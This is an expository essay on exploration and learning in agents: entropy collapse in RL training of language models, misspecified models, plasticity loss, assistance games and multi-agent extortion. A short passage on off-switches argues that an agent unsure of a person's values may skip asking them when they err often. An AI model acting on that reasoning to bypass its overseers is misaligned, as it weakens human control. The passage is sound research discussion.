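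Requiring an agent to explore a fixed number of times can increase its total reward even when the options look bad at first. In the safe-or-uncertain choice, suppose the agent has to try the uncertain option ten times and then stick with whichever option looks better. The ten tries lower its expected reward by 1.5, but the resulting choice adds an average of 0.042 per round, which makes up for the loss after about 36 more rounds. However, the agent makes all ten tries even if the first five fail, whereas a dual controller would decide after each result whether another try was worthwhile.

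### Stable behaviour and premature commitment

Settling early is not necessarily premature. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required research and compared its internal activations across runs. When a question's runs had more similar activations at the fourth step, their lengths tended to vary less (correlation −0.35).

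Much of this association arose because runs that found similar evidence behaved similarly. The activations were also about as similar on questions where the agent kept giving the same wrong answer as on questions it usually got right. Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects stability and can't show by itself that an agent committed prematurely. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy reduced the variation in run length by 28 percent compared with neutral filler text but didn't improve accuracy.

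We can call a commitment premature only if we know that the agent could have gathered evidence that would have improved its choice. Bandit tests make this possible because the experimenter knows which option is best. When Choi and colleagues gave both peers a success rate of 50 percent, the models again stuck mostly to one of them, but this did not lower their expected success rate.

### How success narrows a policy

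A model's context disappears when a task ends, but training can make narrow behaviour last. Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks them. Training then makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and those in worse answers less likely.

Policy entropy measures how much the model's choice of next token can still vary. It is the entropy of the model's probability distribution over the next token, averaged over all positions in its answers. If it falls to zero, the model writes the same answer to a given prompt every time.

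The safe-or-uncertain choice illustrates the feedback loop. Suppose the uncertain option is good and the policy takes it with probability p. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the average update towards that option is proportional to

0.25 × p(1 − p)

The policy's learning speed is 0.0625 when its probability p of trying the uncertain option is 1/2, but only 0.0025 when p is 0.01. If bad luck early in training pushes p down to 0.01, learning becomes 25 times slower than at 1/2, and 92 percent of batches of eight attempts don't include the uncertain option at all. The policy is then unlikely to correct its mistake, because it rarely tries the option it has wrongly abandoned.

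Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), connected this loss of entropy with limits on reasoning performance. They traced the loss to a small share of token updates. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, write the relation for a single position as

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v))

Here π(v) is the probability of token v, and Δz(v) is the amount by which an update changes its score. Entropy falls when updates favour tokens that are already likely. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.325 nats. Raising the likely token's score by 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.306, while raising the unlikely token's score by the same amount increases it to 0.345. A competent model's likely tokens are usually its more successful ones, so training tends to lower entropy.

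Entropy can fall quickly. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model with GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind. Entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and soon approached zero.

Designers can add a bonus for entropy, but the bonus also rewards randomness where the model has good reason to be certain. Xu and colleagues instead estimate whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, and rescale the two groups of updates so that their effects cancel. If one group would lower entropy by 3 units and the other would raise it by 1, the method halves the first group's updates and multiplies the second's by 1.5. On six sets of mathematics problems, they report more stable training and better final results than with existing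 methods.

*T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem in agents that act over many turns, which may keep reasoning or repeating failed actions without learning anything new. The method tracks a signal that combines entropy with the model's confidence in its most likely tokens. When the signal stops changing, the method ends the reasoning and makes the agent act. If the signal hardly differs from the previous turn's, the agent has to generate the turn again. Wang and colleagues report more stable training in online shopping, household and search tasks. Their method cuts some exploration short, so adding variation isn't always the solution.

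### What total entropy hides

In a study from November 2026, Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six algorithms and found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy, which casts doubt on entropy as a measure of useful exploration. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training. The larger model trained with it still solved 71.0 percent of the problems in a mathematics test at the first attempt, compared with 71.8 percent with GRPO and 36.0 percent before training.

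Total entropy can fall because the model makes fewer errors, words the same solution in fewer ways, or loses a valid method. Only the last is a loss of useful exploration. Yu and colleagues therefore sorted correct answers by method and calculated an effective number of methods, which is e raised to the entropy of the distribution of answers across methods. Two methods used equally often count as 2, and a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. Every algorithm reduced this number, by between 0.1 percent and 16 percent, with the largest reduction under GTPO.

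Losing methods seems to matter more over repeated attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the larger model solved 94.8 percent of the problems before training with GTPO and 89.6 percent after. Engländer and colleagues found a similar pattern with supervised training. On AppWorld, a model they had trained only on AppWorld tasks scored 44.2 percent at the first attempt, compared with 34.5 percent for a model trained on more varied tasks. Over ten attempts, the AppWorld-only model scored lower, at 65.8 percent compared with 69.0 percent.

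Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between algorithms may be due to chance. Their results are evidence against using total entropy as a target, but they do not rule out that losing valid methods harms later learning.

Training also stalled in one of their runs, where the larger model's accuracy with an algorithm called Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps and stayed near zero. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so nearly all of them failed. When every answer to a problem fails, none scores above average, so training has nothing to reinforce.

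### Is either loop caution?

The four questions for telling apart kinds of excessive caution give different answers for the two loops.

| Question | Within a task | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent's own choice cut off corrective data? | Yes in the bandit and delegation tests, no when the agent ignores a solution it has found | Yes, if the model learns only from its own answers |
| Is uncertainty the cause? | Not shown | Not in the basic method |
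| Does the loss persist? | For hundreds of rounds in some tests, but a new task starts with a fresh context | Yes, into later tasks |
| Can anything restart learning? | Forced tries, outside calculations, or a lucky random choice | Rare samples, changes to the update rule, or data from another source |

None of the within-task experiments ran the swap check. An experimenter could tell a language model in some runs that an option pays off 35 percent of the time, and in others that the option has a 20 percent chance of paying off 75 percent of the time and an 80 percent chance of paying off 25 percent of the time. If the model avoided the second version more often, uncertainty itself would be deterring it. A model may have picked up a human dislike of unknown odds from its training text. But the known causes of settling early don't require such a dislike, because a greedy model responds to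 average rewards and a model with a frequency bias responds to repetition.

In training, the simplest policy-gradient update has no term for uncertainty about an option's average payoff. If one option is known to pay 0.35 on average and another has the same expected payoff but its true average is uncertain, the expected update is the same for both. Policy entropy measures how varied the model's choices are, not how much the model knows about their results. A policy that always takes the known option has zero entropy whether it has tried the other a thousand times or never.

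## Worlds that the agent's models leave out

Almost every guarantee so far has relied on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. Feldbaum's dual controller relies on it too. In the one-equation system, b is unknown, but the controller is designed with the correct form of the equation, in which the next error is ax + bu plus noise. An agent in a hospital or on the open internet has no such equation to start from, and if the true environment isn't among its models, its estimate of how much it still has to learn can be badly wrong.

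### Certain and wrong

Suppose the safe option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the uncertain option does so with probability 0.55. The agent knows the safe option's probability but assumes the uncertain option's is either 3/4 or 1/4. If it initially gives 3/4 a probability of 0.2, then after 100 tries with 55 successes it is more than 99.99 percent sure that 3/4 is correct. It keeps choosing the uncertain option and gets an average of 0.05 less reward per round than the safe option would give.

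The information gain from another try is now about 0.00004 nats, compared with 0.085 at the start. Information gain measures only how much the try would help identify which listed model is right, and there is almost nothing left to learn about that. But 55 successes are more than four standard deviations too few for a rate of 3/4, and they fit a rate of 1/4 even worse. This poor fit doesn't affect the result of Bayes' rule, which only compares the listed models with each other.

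Comparing predictions with results would expose the mistake, because the agent expects an average squared error of 0.19 and gets 0.29. Prediction error is a poor guide when the agent faces a noisy TV, but here it reveals a mistake that information gain does not.

### The best fit to one's own data

In a world with fixed data, a Bayesian with only wrong models usually ends up believing the one that fits best. For an agent that acts, the best fit also depends on what it does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, gave economists a general way to describe where such an agent can end up. For a single agent, a policy and a belief form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

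1. The policy is optimal under the belief.
2. The belief includes only models that minimise the misfit K, given how often the policy takes each action.

The misfit of a model is

K = Σ (share of rounds with action x) × D(true results of x ‖ the model's results for x)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a result and the probability the model gives it. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If one model's misfit exceeds another's by 0.1, its odds relative to the other shrink by a factor of about e^(0.1t) over t rounds, so its probability soon becomes negligible. Actions the agent never takes have no weight in K.

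One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a worker who thinks the tax rate is the same at every income, although it rises with income. Suppose an income of z thousand is taxed at a rate of z/120, and the effort of earning it is as bad for the worker as losing z²/120 thousand. The best income is then 30,000, which leaves a net benefit of 15,000.

Even a worker who starts at that income will move away from it. The tax rate there is 25 percent, so the worker expects to keep 75 percent of any extra earnings and decides to earn 45,000. The rate turns out to be 37.5 percent, and the worker cuts back to 37,500. The swings shrink and income approaches 40,000, where the worker expects to pay a third in tax and does. The net benefit there is only 13,300, but the worker's experience at that income gives no reason to change.

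Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes finitely many actions and results, small random variations in payoffs, and an agent that cares only about the current round. They extend the proof to agents that plan ahead, provided the best-fitting models all make the same predictions for the actions the agent takes. Under that condition, an agent that plans ahead has no incentive to experiment once its behaviour has settled, even if its model is wrong.

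### A seller who keeps changing prices

Behaviour doesn't have to settle on a single action. In another of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The seller believes average sales follow a straight line, a − bp, where p is the price. The correct line is 42 − 4p, but the seller considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and b from 3 to 3.5.

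| Prices charged so far | Best-fitting line | Predicted revenue at a price of 2 | Predicted revenue at a price of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 − 3p | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | Several lines, such as 37 − 3.5p | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| 2 in 35 periods out of 36 | 40 − 3.33p | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A seller who has only charged 2 expects much more revenue at 10, and one who has only charged 10 expects more at 2, so neither price can last. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 about once in 36 periods and believes that both prices bring in the same amount. Nyarko (1991) studied a special case of this problem in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, and Esponda and Pouzo note that no single price is a steady state in that case.

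The seller's mistake differs from a decoy, which is a wrong model that is right about the action it recommends. An agent with a decoy has the true model on its list and would find it by trying the right action. Esponda and Pouzo prove that whenever the true model is on the list, an agent in equilibrium is right about the results of every action it takes. The seller is wrong about sales at both prices, and expects to sell 6.7 units at a price of 10 even though it sells only 2 on average.

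More exploration wouldn't correct the seller's model. Forcing the seller to charge 10 once in 20 periods would raise the average loss from 1.3 to 2.4 a period. The seller needs to consider other lines, and the repeated failure of its predictions is evidence that it should.

### An option that improves

Such evidence may never appear if the world changes in a way the agent isn't observing. In the safe-or-uncertain choice, suppose the uncertain option pays off 1/4 of the time for the first hundred rounds and 3/4 of the time after that. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that believes payoffs are fixed gives up on the uncertain option after four tries on average. It never returns, and by round 1,000 it has missed out on 225 in payoffs since the change. Its predictions about the safe option are correct throughout, so checking them would not reveal the change.

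Thompson sampling never abandons the option completely, but each past failure makes the agent slower to recognize that the option has improved. After a thousand bad rounds, it typically tries the option only about once in another thousand. Forcing the agent to try the option more often provides more data but doesn't change how the agent interprets them. If it has seen 100 more failures than successes, it needs about 100 more successes than failures to reverse its judgment.

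Control engineers often model an unknown parameter as drifting. If b in the one-equation system changes by a random amount with variance d at each step, the controller's variance becomes

σ²Q/(u²σ² + Q) + d

When the input is near zero, the variance rises by about d per step. The rising variance makes probing more valuable to a dual controller, which eventually probes again. The only thing that can restart a purely cautious controller is still its growing error.

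Something very similar happens in the safe-or-uncertain choice. Suppose the agent thinks the uncertain option has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching between good and bad in each round. If its belief that the option is good has fallen to 1/37, that belief climbs back to its starting value of 0.2 after about 230 rounds without a try. If the agent found the option worth trying at the start, it will then try it again.

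But a greedy agent with the same model never returns to the option. Without new data, its belief approaches 1/2 from below, so the option's expected reward never exceeds the safe option's 0.5. Growing uncertainty restarts learning only if the agent values information or sometimes explores at random.

In many real systems, people do the restarting. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which an algorithm learns while in use, researchers analyse its data, and a revised algorithm replaces it. One of its main examples is health apps that decide when to send notifications. Technology and habits change within a few years, so the revised algorithm may need variables that the old one never recorded. An algorithm that only reweights the models it started with can't add them. But the researchers, too, depend on the data the algorithm collects.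 If it has stopped sending a certain kind of message, they have no recent evidence about whether that kind of message would now work.

### A world bigger than the agent

An agent may need to keep adapting even if the rules of its world never change. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes the "big world hypothesis" of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024), that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent can't store a complete solution. It may do better to keep adjusting an approximate solution to the part of the environment it is in, which researchers call tracking.

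Suppose a robot crosses long stretches of two kinds of ground. The correct setting is 0 on one and 1 on the other, and the ground changes every 1,000 steps. The robot can remember only one number. The best fixed setting is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every step. If the robot instead moves its setting a tenth of the way towards the correct value after each step, its squared error averages about 0.005. It has to relearn the setting each time the ground changes because it can't store a map. With more memory, it could store one and stop learning.

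How well an agent can learn depends on its capacity relative to the complexity of its world. *Learning in a Small/Big World*, a theoretical paper from 2020, studies decision makers with limited memory as the number of possible states of the world grows. If memory grows faster than the number of states, the best achievable learning approaches that of an ideal Bayesian. If memory grows no faster, a gap remains, and under an additional assumption performance eventually gets worse even as memory keeps growing.

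*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the hypothesis by placing the agent inside its environment. The environment is a computer that can run any program. One example is the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its eight neighbours'. The agent is a program running on a finite part of the environment, so the environment is bigger however much the agent grows. By contrast, AIXI has unlimited capacity and stands outside the world it acts on.

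Lewandowski and colleagues prove that in their setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This follows partly from the goal they chose, interactivity, which rewards behaviour that keeps getting more complex but stays predictable from the agent's past experience. In practice, they measure how much continued learning reduces prediction error compared with an agent that has stopped learning. An agent with an ordinary task, such as heating a room, could still stop learning without losing much.

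The opposing view relies on the "Platonic representation hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) that AI models converge on the same representation of reality as they improve. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, if this is right, simulators learned from data could be accurate enough for agents trained in them to work in the real world without further learning. Much recent work implicitly takes this view, while much older work favored the big world hypothesis.

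### Networks that stop being able to learn

A tracking agent has to remain able to learn, and neural networks often lose that ability. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish two kinds of pictures, such as cats and houses, then another two kinds, and so on for thousands of tasks. The tasks didn't get harder. In early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 percent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

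This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting because the network fails to learn new things, whether or not it remembers old ones. It also differs from turn-off because new data keep arriving.

Dohare and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot adapted worse and worse. Even with constant friction, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they were hardly ever active. A failing robot also collects poor data, so this experiment can't fully separate the two problems, but in the picture tasks the network had no influence on its data.

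Plasticity was largely preserved by a penalty that keeps the network's weights small and by continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a few little-used units new random weights. *AltNet* (2025) points out that the cause of plasticity loss is still unknown.

Loss of plasticity may be connected with the end of exploration in agents whose actions are continuous, such as the force at a robot's joint. For these actions, PPO usually chooses a preferred value and adds normal noise, whose standard deviation σ often shrinks too early in training. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain conditions, the average size of the updates' gradients grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the sharpest curvature of the training objective grows at least in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to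 0.1, these grow by factors of at least about 10 and 100, and a step size that used to be safe can overshoot.

In further experiments by Grieco and colleagues, known remedies for plasticity loss appeared to work through their effect on σ. Loss of exploration noise can't be the whole explanation, because the picture classifiers had none. More noise isn't always better, either. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions of simulated robots. The noise helped preserve plasticity in easier tasks but could speed up its loss in harder ones.

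Larger networks lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals they trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. Every model at first benefited from its earlier training or held steady, or began to decline at once, but all eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly than before. With P parameters, the decline began after roughly

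1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of training, so doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolated to a billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens. The measured effects were small, and such an extrapolation is uncertain. But the three smallest models also declined when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages together from the start, so abrupt changes of task aren't necessary.

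### A longer list of models

Giving the agent more models from the start can avoid many of these problems. In the changing version of the safe-or-uncertain choice, adding one parameter, the chance of a switch, was enough to bring the agent back to the uncertain option. The models don't have to include the true one. In Esponda and Pouzo's tax example, a worker who fits a straight line with a free starting point still wrongly believes that each extra unit of income faces the same tax rate, but estimates that rate correctly around the chosen income and therefore chooses the best income.

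These additions work because the designer knows what kind of mistake to expect. A designer who doesn't know could try to include everything, as AIXI does, but there are more than 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, far too many to test. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments under some assumptions, but that such an agent has to be larger than its environment. An agent that is part of the world would also have to model itself, including its own model. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that paradoxes of self-reference make a fully accurate model of this kind impossible in a certain sense, so a faster approximation of AIXI wouldn't be enough.

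A longer list also makes the prior more important. Esponda and Pouzo restrict their theory to models with finitely many parameters because, with infinitely many, Bayesian beliefs may fail to converge to the truth even when the truth is on the list and the agent does not influence the data. For an agent that chooses its own data, a very broad list can also include dogmatic hypotheses that predict ruin for any deviation. Even a harmless hypothesis helps little if its weight is too small. If the agent in the changing example puts the chance of a switch at one in a million per round instead of one in a thousand, its belief takes about 230,000 rounds to return to 0.2.

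## Goals, questions and other agents that are not fixed

Adding more models to the agent's list fills gaps only in its description of the environment. Dual control also assumes that the controller knows its goal, that someone has listed the unknowns and the possible actions, and that the system doesn't react to being studied. All of these assumptions may fail for an assistant that does open-ended work for people alongside other AI agents.

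### Not knowing the goal

In the one-equation system, the controller knows that the target is zero. Suppose instead that a person has a target g in mind and the controller sees only the system's position y. If its belief about g has mean m and variance s², the expected squared error after the next step is

(ay + μu − m)² + σ²u² + s² + Q

The new term s² doesn't multiply the input, so uncertainty about the target doesn't make the controller cautious. No input can reduce it either, because the system's movements carry no information about what the person wants. A controller that can't ask will aim at m forever, which adds an average of s² to the loss at each step. If s² is 4, a question that reveals g lowers the loss by about 4 at every later step.

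*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out a general theory of what are now called assistance games. A human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot learns about θ from what the human does. At least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the goal becomes one more hidden part of Feldbaum's enlarged state. Once the robot can learn nothing more about θ, it should act on the average reward function under its belief, as the controller above does with m.

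The human can also act in order to inform the robot. In one of their examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, the robot's conclusions therefore depend on the human's whole policy as well as on the action it sees, so two staples would support a different conclusion if the human were choosing items to teach the robot.

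An agent that is uncertain about its goal has reason to be cautious when it can still learn more about that goal. Suppose a robot clearing a desk finds a sheet of paper. Throwing it away is worth 1 to the owner, but there is a 10 percent chance that the owner needs it, which would add a loss of 8. A robot that can't ask should throw the paper away, for an expected gain of 0.2. If it can put the paper in a box, at a loss of 0.1, and ask tomorrow, the expected gain is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it should wait.

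An off-switch keeps options open in the same way. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that a robot unsure of the human's utility can have reason to preserve the switch, because the human's decision to use it is evidence about what the human wants. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), this also depends on how rational the human is. Suppose the beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 in the safe-or-uncertain choice are about how much a person would value the uncertain option. Letting the person decide is then worth 0.55 − 0.25e a round, where e is the person's error rate. If the person errs more than a fifth of the time, the agent does better by taking the safe option without asking.

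### A written goal as evidence

Designers usually write down a reward function, which might seem to remove the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, Alice tests a robot on maps of dirt and grass and writes a reward function that works there. Later the robot meets lava, which she never considered. They assume that

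probability of writing w′ if the true reward is w ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training by a robot that follows w′)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. No training map contained lava, so a true reward that heavily penalises lava fits what Alice wrote as well as one that ignores it.

Maximising expected reward would ignore the robot's uncertainty about the reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it sample several reward functions it considered possible and judge each step by the one that scored that step lowest. The robot reliably avoided lava in simple simulations. It did less well when software first sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target, because it then had to infer Alice's goal from behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, which made it harder to work out which rewards were uncertain. Like the 80% pessimist, this robot would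 also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this.

They also found that worst-case planning depends on what counts as zero. Suppose action A is better than B by 5 under one plausible reward function and worse by 1 under another. If B counts as zero, A's worst case is −1 and the robot picks B. If A counts as zero, B's worst case is −5 and the robot picks A. The designer of an agent that is cautious about its goal therefore has to choose a reference point.

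*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume a person has a utility function, and that the only uncertainty is which one. If some values can't be weighed against each other, there is no true θ for the robot to learn. The robot may still become confident in one of its candidates for θ, just as an agent can become certain of a wrong model when the right one isn't among those it considers.

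### Choosing the questions

In Feldbaum's problem, b is given as an unknown in the equation and the cost function determines how much it is worth to learn b, so the controller never has to decide what is worth knowing. The list of actions is also complete. In the safe-or-uncertain choice, an agent would gain from inspecting the uncertain option before the first round, but an agent that plans over beliefs can't consider inspection unless someone has put it on the list of actions.

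Nobody can write such a list for a language-model agent that acts through sentences, searches and commands. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current agents of this kind explore only by varying how they sample from a fixed model. They would call an agent curious only if it meets the first four of these commitments, and add the fifth for open-ended work:

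1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, and not merely what it will itself write.
2. These predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context in which it arose.
5. The agent decides for itself what to predict.

Researchers have built systems that pursue the first four commitments. WorldLLM, for example, keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each observation and picks actions using a reward for prediction error, but people define the range of hypotheses. AutoDiscovery comes closest to the fifth. It has no set research goal and looks for hypotheses on which an experiment would greatly change its belief, though only within datasets that people supply.

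A cost function determines which questions to ask if the job is to keep a room at 20 degrees, but not if it is to find something interesting about a new material. An agent could rank questions by learning progress, but it would then keep reading the endless book of black and white pages. Any ranking of questions acts as a goal, so the agent needs either a ranking from a designer or some way to judge its own.

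The third commitment also requires an intrinsic reward, which dual control doesn't. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test in which the agent should prefer the more informative of two actions with similar task value, and lose this preference when researchers remove its intrinsic reward. An ideal dual controller has no intrinsic reward and probes because information improves later control, so it wouldn't count as curious by this definition.

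### Does learning in context count?

A language model's predictions improve with each observation in its context, which some researchers describe as implicit Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues consider the objection that a language model therefore already updates its model of the environment. They accept that in-context learning can satisfy the first two commitments, with limitations, but argue that it gives the agent no reason to seek informative actions and that the improvement disappears with the context. They cite *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, which trained a policy to maximise a frozen model's learning progress. This worked only when the actions didn't change the environment.

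Amayuelas and colleagues' point that the function from context to predictions stays fixed is less convincing. The controller in the one-equation system also uses a fixed function, Bayes' rule, and only the mean and variance it works on change. If a language model's computation in context tracks equivalent quantities, the model updates its beliefs in the sense that dual control requires. Experiments have to settle whether it then acts to improve them. For systems whose workings are hidden in a network, they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent.

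Two other objections are easier to answer. Agents that use tools do interact with their environment, but interaction alone doesn't improve a prediction. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but usually between tasks, too late to help the agent choose its next action in the current task.

### Environments that learn

The coefficient b stays the same however the controller tries to estimate it, but a competitor or another AI agent may change its behaviour in response to being probed. An agent's readiness to learn can then become a weakness.

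In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. An opponent could play repeatedly by this rule:

| What happened in the last round | Probability that the opponent cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0.5 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 0.3 |
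| Both defected | 0 |

An agent that always defects soon gets 1 a round. If the agent instead learns the opponent's rule and responds optimally, it always cooperates and averages 1.43 a round, while the opponent averages 2.29. Game theorists call this extortion. This works only because the agent adapts, since the opponent would also end up with 1 a round against a player who always defects.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, observed extortion between neural networks playing 100-round games. They first trained an agent against random fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent and adapt within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, and the second learned to extort the first. When two extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

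Agents that trained against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also ended up cooperating. But when the researchers told the agents at the start of each game whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting. Extra information can't make an ideal dual controller do worse on average, because the controller can ignore it. But in this experiment, extra information about the opponent left both players worse off. The experiment covers one game and small networks, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

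People may also respond strategically when an agent asks what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences. The people first choose among options to show what they like, and the robot then maximises their total payoff. Someone may gain by choosing misleadingly, but they are less tempted to do so because they have to take a worse option in the meantime.

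### An agent inside its own model

When two agents model each other, even realizability becomes hard to define. Suppose each agent has a list of strategies the other might use and plans its best response. Agent 1's best response may be missing from agent 2's list. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs and therefore agent 2's best response, which may now be missing from agent 1's list.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are lists broad enough to end this loop. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that contain the agents themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. If the true universe is on an agent's list, the agent's predictions along the path it actually follows converge to the truth. In ordinary dual control, b is the same for every controller, but here the true universe depends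 on the agent's prior and planning method, because these determine how the agent behaves.

An embedded agent's action can also be evidence about the world before anything responds to it. Suppose the agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma and, whichever move it makes, assigns probability α to facing an exact copy of itself. An opponent that isn't a copy chooses independently. With the payoffs above, an agent that treats its choice as evidence about its opponent's choice expects more from cooperating if α is above 1/2. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice, so it recommends defecting. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they model, but that view remains disputed.

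This kind of evidence can make a dogmatic belief worse, because the agent may think that merely departing from its usual policy would reveal that it lives in a world with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in any environment, any set of deterministic policies is optimal under some beliefs that the agents' experience never contradicts.

### Is it all dual control?

A defender of the analogy can answer that these cases only enlarge the hidden state. The agent could hold one belief about the physics, the person's goal, the other agents' strategies and its own future behaviour. Planning over that belief is still Bayes-adaptive planning, and therefore dual control.

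For unknown goals, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the answer to reduce an assistance game to a planning problem for a single agent, which is exponentially easier than the general problem of planning for two agents with private information. Earlier experiments mostly had around ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰. But the method requires a model of how people's actions depend on their goals. A person who likes an option and always answers correctly gives the same answers as one who dislikes it and always answers wrongly. If the agent considers both equally likely, it cannot tell them apart, however many questions it asks. The reduction also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality.

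When the agent chooses its own questions, the answer only restates the problem. The single belief would have to include everything the agent might ever ask about, and deciding what to include is the task that the fifth commitment describes.

The theory's treatment of other agents is an ideal to approximate. The universal agents of Meulemans and colleagues are incomputable, and they can predict each other consistently only if they all consult the same hypothetical oracle. Any practical version would probably consider a set of possible universes that excludes the true one.

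The one-equation system shows what changes when everything goes into one belief.

| Quantity | What dual control assumes | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| x, the error | The target is known | Measuring the system no longer reveals the error |
| b, the effect of the input | b doesn't depend on who is controlling the system | b becomes another agent's strategy, which may depend on the controller's own rule |
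| σ², the uncertainty about b | Someone has named b as an unknown | A quantity missing from the model has no variance |
| u²/Q, the precision gained from an input | The noise doesn't react to the input | A larger input may reveal less, if the other agent hides its response |
| u, the input | Choosing u is not itself evidence about b | The belief can change before the next error appears |

Only the error is simple to fix, by adding the target's mean and variance to the belief and letting the controller ask about the target. If b is another agent's strategy, the controller needs beliefs about how that agent will respond to every possible history, including those in which the controller probes. The expected cost of a plan is still defined, but the formula for the cautious input no longer applies, because no single σ² in its denominator can represent these beliefs.
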